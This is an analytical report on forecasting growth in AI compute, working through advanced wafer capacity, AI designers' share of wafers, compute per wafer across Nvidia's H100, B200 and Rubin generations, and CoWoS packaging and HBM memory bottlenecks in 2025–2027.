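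The 70% starts from a small base. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It bases this on press reports that the first version of the 3 nm process reached about 60,000 a month in its first year, and on TSMC's statement that N2 will have 45% more capacity at the same stage. Growth of 70% would add 63,000 wafers a month in 2027, which is about 5% of SEMI's 1.16 million for the whole industry at 7 nm and below.

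SEMI's own numbers contain the same effect. It expected capacity at 2 nm and below to go from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028, which is at least 36% a year. Subtracting those wafers from the totals leaves everything between 7 nm and 3 nm, where capacity would grow by no more than about 6% a year. Together they grow about 13% a year. (SEMI's starting figure for 2 nm looks high beside the estimate for TSMC. SEMI includes other manufacturers, and it may count a production line before the line is making chips for customers.)

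Capacity at a new node can also come from converting an older one. TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is fairly cheap because the newer process uses 85% to 90% of the same tools. Suppose a company can process 100,000 wafers a month on each node and converts a quarter of its 5 nm capacity. Its 3 nm capacity rises 25%, but its total capacity stays at 200,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 25% figure isn't affected by such conversions because it covers both nodes together.

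Average growth of 25% a year for five years triples capacity, but TSMC was only beginning 3 nm production at the start of the period, and that launch accounts for a good part of the increase. Growth in 2026 and 2027 could therefore be well below 25%. This is one reason TSMC's figure need not contradict the slow growth that SEMI's forecast implies for older nodes. SEMI's forecast also includes 7 nm lines and other companies, and it predates most of TSMC's current expansion plan, under which TSMC is building or converting nine factory sections a year instead of its usual four.

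### The definition that fits

The 20% figure is roughly right, though a little high, for growth in the world's capacity to make wafers at 7 nm and below. SEMI expected that capacity to grow by 15% in 2025, 18% in 2026 and an average of 14% a year up to 2028. At 20% a year, capacity would slightly more than double between 2024 and 2028, while at 14% it would rise by 69%. The words "in operation" should be removed because they make the figure a claim about installed chips, which is wrong by a factor of five.

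The 20% figure is probably too low for forecasts of AI compute. Most new accelerators use 5 nm or 3 nm dies, so the 7 nm lines that lower SEMI's average have little bearing on them. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is growing 25% a year on average, not counting its new 2 nm lines.

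## How compute can triple while wafer output grows slowly

Chip manufacturers add perhaps 15% to 20% to their advanced wafer capacity in a year, while the AI compute sold in a year grows about 2.5×. Both rates can hold because AI designers buy a growing part of the wafers and get more computing power out of each one. For any year:

computing power added = advanced wafers × AI share of wafers × computing power per AI wafer

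When quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too, so:

growth in annual additions = growth in advanced wafers × growth in AI share of wafers × growth in computing power per wafer

This identity holds by definition, so a forecast based on it can be wrong only if its inputs are wrong. Any three of the four growth rates determine the fourth.

"Advanced wafers" means all the wafers that factories finish at the chosen nodes, here 5 nm and below, including those for phones and laptops.

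The AI share is the fraction of those wafers that becomes logic dies for accelerators. It can rise faster than factories can expand because AI chip designers can outbid other customers for existing capacity, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. It is also the only factor with a fixed ceiling, 100%.

Computing power per wafer is the combined performance, in H100-equivalents, of the accelerators made from an average AI wafer. It depends on how many dies fit on the wafer, how many of them work and how fast each one is.

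All the inputs need the same node cut-off, and the dates have to allow for the lag between wafers and finished accelerators.

### What drove growth in 2025

Epoch AI estimates wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by a typical wafer price, then scaling up to include other manufacturers. Its quarterly figures add up to about 2.5 million wafers at 5 nm and below in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, or 1.53 times as many. The share of these wafers going to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon grew about 1.4×, from about 7.1% to about 10%. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each year grew 2.7×, so computing power per wafer must have grown about 1.25×.

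AI designers used roughly 177,000 wafers in 2024 and 383,000 in 2025, and the computing power per wafer rose from about 27 to 34 H100-equivalents. Both per-wafer figures are slightly too high because the sales data include Huawei's chips, which are made in other factories. On a logarithmic scale, higher wafer output accounted for about 43% of the growth in computing power, AI's rising share of wafers for about 34%, and the increase in computing power per wafer for the rest.

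Part of the wafer growth came from TSMC's 3 nm production, which was still expanding. Epoch AI's estimate for that node rose 1.8×, against 1.4× for 5 nm. These estimates may overstate the growth because Epoch AI uses the same wafer prices in every quarter. If TSMC raised its prices, the method would count the extra revenue as extra wafers. With a 5% price rise between the two years, wafer growth would have been about 1.46× and growth in the AI share about 1.48×. The gain per wafer would not change, because Epoch AI calculates AI designers' wafer use from the number of chips they made, not from TSMC's revenue.

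Unsold chips lowered the gain per wafer. Nvidia wrote off 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the US restricted exports and reportedly held another 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Those chips used perhaps 25,000 to 40,000 wafers, mostly in 2025, but added nothing to sales. Without them, the gain would have been closer to 1.3×.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that wafer output grows 1.2× a year and computing power per wafer grows 1.4×. Together they multiply annual additions of AI compute by 1.68. For additions to triple each year, AI's share of wafers has to grow by 3 ÷ 1.68, or about 1.8× a year. For additions to grow 2.5×, the share has to grow about 1.5×.

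Epoch AI's estimates of the AI share in 2025 range from 10% to 12%, and the example starts from the 12% figure.

| Year | AI share needed if additions triple | AI share needed if additions grow 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 21% | 18% |
| 2027 | 38% | 27% |
| 2028 | 68% | 40% |
| 2029 | 122% (impossible) | 59% |
| 2030 | – | 88% |
| 2031 | – | 130% (impossible) |

The time until the share reaches 100% is

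years = ln(100% ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(required yearly growth in the share)

which gives 3.7 years for tripling and 5.3 years for growth of 2.5×. From then on, additions can grow only as fast as wafers and computing power per wafer allow, which is about 1.7× a year.

A share that starts at 12% can rise 8.3-fold in total, however long that takes. Faster growth uses up this reserve sooner.

The installed stock would slow more gradually than annual additions. In the 2.5× case, additions grow 1.9× in 2031, as the share rises from 88% to 100%, and 1.7× a year after that. If the stock had grown 2.5× a year through 2030, it would grow about 2.2× in 2031, 1.9× in 2032 and 1.8× in 2033.

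### Why computing power per chip misleads

The 1.4× figure per wafer is lower than Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per chip has grown 1.6× a year since 2015. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave a higher rate per chip in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, saying that Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years, which is 1.7× to 2× a year. These rates describe whole packages, and a package can get faster by containing more silicon.

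The H100 and B200 show how large the difference can be. Nvidia rates the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for 8-bit numbers. This rating assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the chip's speed by skipping zeros that occur in a regular pattern. The dense rating, which is the basis for H100-equivalents, is half as high, at 1,979 teraFLOPS.

For a server with eight B200s, a datasheet from Nvidia (2026) lists 72 petaFLOPS with sparsity and 36 without, so each B200 has a dense rating of 4.5. Lenovo Press gives the same figure for a B200 that draws 1,000 watts. Nvidia's own comparison of its chip generations puts Blackwell at 5 petaFLOPS, with power of up to 1,200 watts. The B200 package is therefore 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the H100. (Dividing the B200's sparse rating by the H100's dense one would give 4.5 times, an easy mistake to make with specification sheets.)

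But the B200 package contains two logic dies and the H100 only one, so the gain per die is 14% to 26%. The dies are almost the same size. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists 814 mm² for the H100's die and more than 1,600 mm² for Blackwell's pair.

A wafer holds about 65 dies of this size. If 70% of them work and packaging ruins another 5%, the wafer supplies about 43 H100s or 22 B200s. Those B200s equal 49 to 55 H100-equivalents, so compute per wafer has grown by the same 14% to 26%, even though each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100.

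Nvidia had little choice but to use two dies in each Blackwell package, because its largest dies had already reached the reticle limit, the maximum area a lithography machine can expose at once. The main dies of the three previous generations all measured between 814 and 826 mm². Computing power per package was a fair guide to computing power per wafer while each package held one die of that size, but it stopped being one with Blackwell because each package held two.

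Nvidia's headline comparisons also include other changes in the gain. The company describes the B300 as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 15 petaFLOPS at 4 bits with 2 petaFLOPS at 8 bits. The B300's second die accounts for a factor of 2, the shorter numbers for another 2, and extra 4-bit hardware for 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.25 is the gain per die at 8 bits.

### Where the gain per wafer comes from

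After the small gain from H100 to B200, progress sped up again with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Like Blackwell, Rubin uses two dies at the reticle limit, but it has 336 billion transistors, up from 208 billion. TechSpot reports that a Rubin rack performs 1.2 exaFLOPS (1,200 petaFLOPS) of 8-bit training arithmetic. Lockwood's technical notes on the chip list 72 packages per rack, so each package performs about 16.7 petaFLOPS and each die about 8.3.

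| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 7 nm | 5 nm family | 5 nm family | 3 nm |
| Logic dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors per die | 54 billion | 80 billion | 104 billion | 168 billion |
| Dense 8-bit petaFLOPS per package* | 0.62 | 1.98 | 4.5–5 | 16.7 |
| Dense 8-bit petaFLOPS per die* | 0.62 | 1.98 | 2.25–2.5 | 8.3 |

*The A100's rating is for 8-bit whole numbers.

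From the H100 to Rubin, computing power per die rose 4.2-fold in four years, or about 1.4× a year, the rate used in the worked example. Nearly all of the gain came in the last two years, when Nvidia moved to a new node. The step from the A100 to the H100 also brought a new node and a gain of about 3.2×. Applying 1.4× to every year will therefore overestimate the gain in some years and underestimate it in others. Dylan Patel expects Rubin to reach very high volume in 2027, so the average gain per wafer should be well above 1.4× around then. It could fall well below 1.4× afterwards if the next generation stays on the same node.

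Smaller transistors are the steadiest source of growth. Dies can't get much bigger, so adding transistors means packing them more densely. The number of transistors per die has grown about 21% a year since 2020. Manufacturers can repeat this gain as long as they keep introducing denser nodes, although each new node needs new or converted production lines.

Better design accounts for most of the rest. Dividing a chip's 8-bit speed by its number of transistors separates the effect of design from that of transistor count. The H100 did about twice as much arithmetic per transistor as the A100, the B200 did no better than the H100, and Rubin has doubled the figure again. Designers do this mainly by enlarging the Tensor Cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Rubin's Tensor Cores process twice as much data per clock cycle as Blackwell's.

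A die's speed depends on how many Tensor Cores it has as well as how fast each one is. According to Tirumala and Wong, each of Blackwell's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per clock cycle as one of Hopper's and runs at a higher clock speed. But speed per die rose by only 14% to 26%, so each Blackwell die must contain far fewer of these units.

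Designers can repeat such gains, but probably not indefinitely, because arithmetic circuits compete for space with everything else on the die. The extra arithmetic also needs more data from memory, so these gains depend on progress in HBM. Rubin's memory bandwidth is 2.8 times Blackwell's, slightly less than the gain in 8-bit speed.

Lower precision was a large source of past growth. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a keynote by its research chief Bill Dally, explains a roughly 1,000-fold gain in single-chip inference speed over ten years. Dally attributed about 16× to shorter number formats, 12.5× to more complex instructions, 2× to sparsity and only 2.5× to better manufacturing processes. The 2.5× probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because designers needed more transistors to build circuits for the complex instructions. Between Nvidia's Volta and Hopper generations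 alone, transistors on a die of the same size rose from 21 billion to 80 billion.

AI developers have already made most of the gain available from shorter numbers. They have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Four bits seem to work for inference. In Nvidia's tests, a 340-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at both 16 and 4 bits. Even if 2 bits worked as well, speed would double only once more. Shorter numbers don't affect the 1.4× figure, because H100-equivalents measure speed at a fixed 8 bits.

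Yield, the fraction of dies that pass testing, offers the least room for lasting growth. Epoch AI puts it at 50% to 85% on advanced nodes, with lower values for larger dies. Raising yield from 50% to 85% would increase a wafer's output by 70%, but going from 85% to 100% would add only 18%. Yields also tend to start low on a new node, so part of each improvement only makes up for the drop caused by switching nodes.

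If design gains stopped and yields stayed level, computing power per wafer would grow only as fast as transistor density, about 1.2× a year, which is a reasonable pessimistic case.

### How the assumptions change the date

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the worked example.

| Assumption | Years to the limit if additions triple | Years to the limit if additions grow 2.5× | Yearly growth afterwards |
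|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.68× |
| Wafers grow 1.15× | 3.4 | 4.8 | 1.61× |
| Wafers grow 1.5× | 5.9 | 12.2 | 2.1× |
| Computing power per wafer grows 1.2× | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.44× |
| Computing power per wafer grows 1.6× | 4.8 | 8.0 | 1.92× |
| AI share starts at 10% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 1.68× |
| AI share cannot exceed 50% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.68× |

The starting share has little effect on when the limit arrives. If the share had been 6% in 2025 instead of the assumed 12%, the limit would come 1.2 years later with compute tripling each year, or 1.7 years later with compute growing 2.5× a year.

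Growth in computing power per wafer matters much more, especially in the slower case. Using the 1.6× trend for packages by mistake would put the limit eight years away instead of five.

If wafer output grew 1.5× a year, roughly the 2025 rate, the limit would be postponed the longest. Total output would reach about 29 million wafers a year by 2030, compared with 9.5 million at 1.2×. But the 2025 rate is weak evidence that output will grow this fast for five more years, because it covers only one year and came partly from a node that was still starting up.

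Phones and laptops will keep some of the wafer supply, so the assumption that AI could take all of it is too generous. AI data centres also need advanced chips other than accelerators. Each Nvidia GB200 rack has 72 accelerators, which contain 144 logic dies, and 18 switch chips that carry data between them. Each switch chip measures more than 800 mm² and uses the same manufacturing process as Blackwell. If every wafer went into racks like these, accelerators would get at most 89% of them, even before counting each rack's 36 central processors. Epoch AI leaves networking chips out of its AI share.

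Growth would probably slow before AI's share of wafer capacity reached its ceiling, whatever that is. AI designers can first take capacity from the customers who value it least. The remaining customers will be those willing to pay the most, so each further percentage point is likely to cost more.

### When a single node fills up

The worked example treats all advanced wafers as interchangeable, but a die designed for 3 nm can't be made on a 5 nm line without a redesign, and it would lose much of its speed. Google and AMD already use 3 nm, and Nvidia is moving to it with Rubin, so demand for AI chips could exhaust the supply of 3 nm wafers long before it takes up most of the world's advanced wafer output.

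That could happen earlier if all accelerators used 3 nm dies. Epoch AI estimates that 3 nm made up about 37% of wafers at 5 nm and below in 2025. If that proportion stayed the same, the AI share of all advanced wafers could rise only to 37%. By the same formula, it would rise from 12% to 37% in 1.9 years if additions tripled and 2.8 years if they grew 2.5×. To reach 37%, other customers would have to give up the node completely, and in 2025 Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined.

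This is a better warning for the next few years than the date for all advanced wafers, but it assumes that 3 nm output grows no faster than the total. Manufacturers can convert 5 nm lines to 3 nm, and other customers may free some 3 nm capacity by moving to 2 nm. In the 2.5× case, AI designers need about 1.8 times as many wafers each year as the year before. If 3 nm output grew 1.5× a year, they would need about 55% of it in 2028, but if it grew 1.2× a year, they would need more than all of it.

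AI designers could also keep making some accelerators at 5 nm. At equal yields, though, a 5 nm wafer of Blackwell dies provides only about 30% of the computing power of a 3 nm wafer of Rubin dies. If 3 nm wafers are scarce, the AI share might therefore still rise while computing power per wafer grows more slowly. A forecast can account for this by applying the identity to each node separately and adding the results.

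## How to find the limiting input: packaging and memory

In 2025 the four largest US designers of AI accelerators used only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic wafers. A forecaster who looked at nothing else would conclude that they could have made several times as many chips. But every accelerator also needs HBM and a place on a CoWoS packaging line, and production can't grow once any of the three runs out:

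maximum accelerators = smallest value of (supply of an input that AI designers can get ÷ amount needed per accelerator)

Companies publish almost none of these numbers, so analysts have to estimate both the supply and the use of each input.

### How Epoch AI compared supply with use

In a March 2026 study, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI made this comparison for 2025, covering the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

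Somala first estimated the supply of each input. He used TSMC's revenue, typical wafer prices and the company's market share to estimate 3.2 to 3.5 million logic wafers at 3 to 5 nm. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Somala took analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumed a steady rise in between, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. He measured HBM supply in dollars rather than gigabytes, starting from estimates by the memory maker Micron that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. The supply for accelerators made in 2025 came to $31.6 billion, which is lower than Micron's 2025 figure because some of the memory dates from late 2024, when the market was smaller.

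The second step converts the number of accelerators into the amount of each input they used. Epoch AI gives these formulas:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte ÷ share of packages that work

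The share of packages that work appears in all three because a failed package also ruins the dies and memory inside it.

As an illustration, suppose Nvidia makes one million B300s, each with two logic dies and 288 GB of HBM. A logic wafer holds 65 dies, of which 70% work. The two dies and eight memory stacks cover roughly 2,600 mm², so about 14 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. Of these packages, 95% work. HBM costs $15 per gigabyte.

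| Input | Needed for one million B300s | Supply in Epoch AI's study | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 46,000 | 3.2–3.5 million | 1.3–1.4% |
| CoWoS wafers | 75,000 | 580,000–625,000 | 12–13% |
| HBM | $4.5 billion | $31.6 billion | 14% |

The same million accelerators use about ten times as large a share of the packaging and memory supply as of the logic wafer supply. They need more packaging wafers than logic wafers because the interposer must hold the memory stacks as well as the logic dies. They use the smallest share of the logic supply because it is more than five times the packaging supply, and most of it goes into phones, computers and other products.

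### Lags and unsold chips

The third step corrects for timing. Manufacturers use the inputs weeks before the accelerator is sold, so Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of a quarter's packaging and HBM to the previous quarter. It counts a logic wafer when TSMC finishes it, because its supply estimate comes from revenue on finished wafers. It counts packaging when a chip enters the packaging line, because the published capacity figures measure how much the line can process, and a chip takes up space there until it leaves.

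Sales figures also leave out unsold chips. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Accounting rules value inventory at what it cost to make, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing these sums by the cost of a chip's components instead of its selling price. An H200's components cost about $3,480, so the 700,000 H200s Nvidia reportedly held account for about $2.4 billion of the finished goods. For the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, dividing the company's $1.9 billion write-down by the component cost gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports.

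Unfinished products are harder to convert, because some have used only a logic wafer and others have gone into packaging with their memory. The March study assumed an even split. Epoch AI later raised the packaged share to 70%, because an unfinished chip spends most of its time in packaging and final assembly. The March study made no correction for Google and Amazon, whose partners hold the unfinished chips, so it probably underestimated their use. The later version projects their early 2026 production from recent growth. For Amazon, it assumes 390,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter, up from 335,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

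Almost every number in this chain is uncertain, so the shares are estimated with a Monte Carlo simulation like the one for chip sales. The current dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, uses 10,000 random draws. The March study drew each number independently, so errors often cancel out. If the real errors mostly shift the shares in the same direction, the published intervals are too narrow.

### Does high use mean a bottleneck?

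The March study found that the four designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but about 12% of its advanced logic. Later revisions changed these figures to 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on production in 2025.

The conclusion is probably right, but high shares alone don't prove it. Only the CoWoS figure compares use with capacity, so it is the only one that can show whether the production lines were full. The HBM figure compares the designers' use with the value of all HBM sold. AI companies could buy 90% of that even if memory makers had idle factories, because hardly anyone else wants HBM. The logic figure is also based on wafers that TSMC sold, so a share of 10% is possible even if its factories are full, as long as they make mostly phone chips.

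To identify a bottleneck, a forecaster also needs to know whether AI chip designers could have bought more of an input by paying more. They could have bought more logic, at least to some extent, by outbidding phone and PC companies, so Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025. Packaging and HBM had few other customers to outbid, so more supply required new production lines. The HBM market supports this, since all three makers had effectively sold out and large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV tools.

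The quarterly estimates are more informative than the annual ones because the bottleneck changed during the period. The last two columns below show how much more the designers could have made if they had taken all the remaining supply.

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS used | Share of HBM used | Extra output before CoWoS ran out | Extra output before HBM ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% | 2% | 56% |
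| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% | 1% | 18% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% | 19% | 3% |

During 2025, the tighter limit shifted from packaging to memory. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity over the year, while Nvidia moved to chips with far more memory. A B300 has 288 GB of HBM, compared with 80 GB in an H100. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the HBM market only doubled.

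Not all of the leftover supply was usable. Much of the HBM that the four designers didn't buy in late 2024 went to Chinese companies, which were stockpiling before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks in December alone. Epoch AI assumes that most of these were HBM2e, an older type that Nvidia's newest accelerators can't use. Packaging also comes in several types. Hopper and most of its rivals use CoWoS-S, which has a single silicon interposer, while Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges. In mid-2025 the industry reported unused stock of CoWoS-S and a shortage of CoWoS-L. Packaging could therefore have limited Blackwell production in late 2025, despite the 84% figure for that period.

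The leftover share also includes errors in the estimates and chips from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft. For 2025 as a whole, the chance that the tracked designers' estimated use exceeds total supply is about 5% for HBM and close to zero for CoWoS. The quarterly figures are less reliable, and the two most striking in the table, CoWoS in early 2025 and HBM in late 2025, are among the least reliable. The late-2025 HBM figure depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigns to that quarter.

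Other analysts reach similar totals. TrendForce put the four designers' combined share of 2025 HBM spending at 95%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google's partner Broadcom in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 81,000, but the higher figure may include chips for other customers. Even if Google used all the extra wafers, the four designers' share of CoWoS would rise by about two percentage points. The agreement is weaker evidence about total capacity, because Epoch AI takes its capacity figures from the same small group of analysts.

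Measuring HBM in dollars also overstates Nvidia's share of memory if Nvidia pays more per gigabyte than other buyers. Epoch AI corrects for price differences between generations of HBM, but contract prices for the same generation can differ too.

### How packaging capacity grew ninefold in three years

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
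| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |
| 2026 (reported) | about 130,000 | 1.9× |
| 2027 (target) | at least 200,000 | 1.5× |

The figures up to 2025 are analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses, and the later ones come mostly from equipment suppliers and investors. According to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese report based on supply-chain sources, TSMC had planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but was on course to pass 130,000. The same sources treat 200,000 for 2027 as a minimum, and some in the market hope for 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives a slower schedule that reaches 260,000 by 2028.

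Annual output forecasts are consistent with the year-end figures in the table. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026) cites a projection of 1.3 million packaging wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. A steady rise between the year-end figures would give 1.2 million in 2026 and just under 2 million in 2027.

TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). At 80% a year, capacity would rise about 19-fold in five years. The article on wafer prices describes the increase as "about 80% from 2022 to 2027", but that can't be the total for the whole period, because capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

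The world's capacity for logic wafers at 7 nm and below grew by only about 15% in 2025. Packaging can expand faster, mainly because the work is less demanding. The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the circuits on a logic die, so manufacturers need less investment per unit of capacity and no EUV tools, which cost more than $150 million each. Delivery times for packaging equipment are also fairly short, at seven to nine months according to reports from July.

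Other companies can also do part of the packaging. According to TrendForce, the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News estimated that specialist packaging firms would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers of monthly capacity in 2026. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, names ASE of Taiwan as the main beneficiary of orders that TSMC can't handle. Some chip designers are considering EMIB, Intel's packaging process.

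Packaging capacity started from a very low level, so part of this growth can't continue. The planned increase for 2027 is already smaller in percentage terms. HardverFokusz's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that a new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output. Once TSMC has filled its existing buildings with equipment, further growth will depend on plants it started building years earlier.

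### Why packaging was still scarce in late 2026

In mid-2025 the research arm of DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, thought a CoWoS shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely. It expected worldwide capacity of 1.3 million wafers that year, including similar processes at other companies. TSMC alone has probably come close to that number. DIGITIMES had also forecast that shipments of high-end accelerators would rise by just under 30%, but demand grew much faster and caused a shortage.

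In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still described CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In June, investors had estimated that supply was about 20% short of demand and expected the gap to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. Nvidia had booked more than half of the capacity for 2026 and 2027 (Chen and Chen, *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*).

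The shortage persists partly because packages keep getting bigger. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages of up to 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 mm². By 2028, it plans to reach 14 times the limit, or about 12,000 mm², enough for about 10 logic dies and 20 HBM stacks. Even without waste at the edge, a wafer could hold only 15 of the smaller packages or 5 of the larger ones. HardverFokusz adds that larger packages with more HBM take longer to test and reduce the number of wafers the machines can process per hour. Growth in monthly wafer capacity therefore overstates growth in the number of packages.

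This matters less for computing power, since a larger package also contains more dies. But large rectangles fit poorly on a round wafer. TSMC is developing a version called CoPoS that replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel, and plans pilot production for mid-2027. Mass production would follow in 2028 or 2029, too late to help with the current shortage. Higher yields can't help much either, because CoWoS yields are reportedly above 98% already (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

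Demand has also spread beyond accelerators. A report on the website Wallstreetcn, 许, in *报道：台积电拟上调先进封装价格10%-20%，英伟达、AMD成本承压*, names server processors as a growing source of orders.

In October, supply-chain sources said that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though the company hadn't confirmed it (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Such an increase would probably do little to reduce demand. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at about $17,000, or roughly $1,300 per working B300 package under the assumptions above. A 20% increase would add about $260 to a chip that sells for around $43,000.

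Computing power can grow quickly even when packaging is scarce. If CoWoS capacity grows 1.5× in 2027, annual additions of AI compute can grow 2.5× if computing power per packaging wafer rises about 1.7×. A Rubin package performs 3.3 to 3.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a B200, so the switch to Rubin could provide that gain unless the package takes up much more room on the wafer. But Rubin also needs 3 nm wafers and the newest generation of HBM, both of which are scarce.

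### Why HBM uses so much factory capacity

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. It takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Huang reports that Micron has put the ratio at about three to one and said that it rises with each new generation of HBM.

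Thousands of vertical wires run through the silicon to connect the stacked dies. These wires and the circuits for HBM's very wide data connection take up space that would otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also increases losses, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 98% chance of success, about 78% of stacks work.

If high-bandwidth memory takes three or four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the 288 GB in a single B300 uses the wafer area of 860 to 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 to 96 iPhones with 12 GB each.

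The industry entered this boom with few new factories under way. Memory makers lost money in 2023 because prices were very low, so they stopped building. In the March 2026 interview on limits to AI compute, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, had been increasing the demand for memory since 2024, but that prices took about a year to reflect this and the makers took another three to six months to begin construction. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* adds a political cause, the strict licensing rules that the US government had imposed on American equipment for Samsung and SK Hynix.

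A memory factory takes about two years to build, so Patel expects no large addition to capacity until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, he thinks the main limit will be a lack of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. Buying more machines wouldn't help because memory makers have nowhere to put them. Micron has bought an older chip factory in Taiwan to get space sooner, and SK Hynix and Samsung are squeezing more production into their existing sites.

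It is hard to say which input limited accelerator production in late 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC was short of both advanced wafers and packaging, and HBM was scarce as well. For most of 2027, memory supply looks harder to expand than packaging, because TSMC can install packaging equipment within a year of ordering it, while most new DRAM factories will open after 2027.

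### How AI takes memory from phones and PCs

With few new factories, memory makers can supply more HBM only by making less of something else. The same is true of the DRAM that AI servers' ordinary processors need in large amounts. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly signed agreements for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Contrary Research gives the same number and says it could be 40% of the world's supply. How much OpenAI has taken isn't public.

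Phone makers are poorly placed to compete for memory. Patel calculated in March that the cost of the 12 GB of DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to about $150. Apple can absorb some of the increase or pass it on to customers, but memory makes up more of the cost of a cheap phone, and manufacturers earn less on each one. Patel's analysts had seen Xiaomi and Oppo halve production of cheap and mid-range models. He projected that worldwide phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027.

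The fall would release less memory than those numbers suggest, because the phones that disappear have less memory than the ones that remain. If 300 million fewer phones were made, and each would have had 6 GB, the wafers saved would provide enough HBM for about 1.8 million B300s, since HBM takes 3.5 times the area per bit. Nvidia was selling about a million accelerators a quarter in late 2025, so cutting phone production by more than 25% would free enough memory for about five months of sales.

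Phone production was shrinking by October 2026, according to TrendForce's analysts in 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, but they gave no figure that would test Patel's projection. Memory makers were moving capacity from phones to servers because servers were more profitable. PC makers kept buying despite weak sales, since they expected the supply of PC memory to shrink in 2027.

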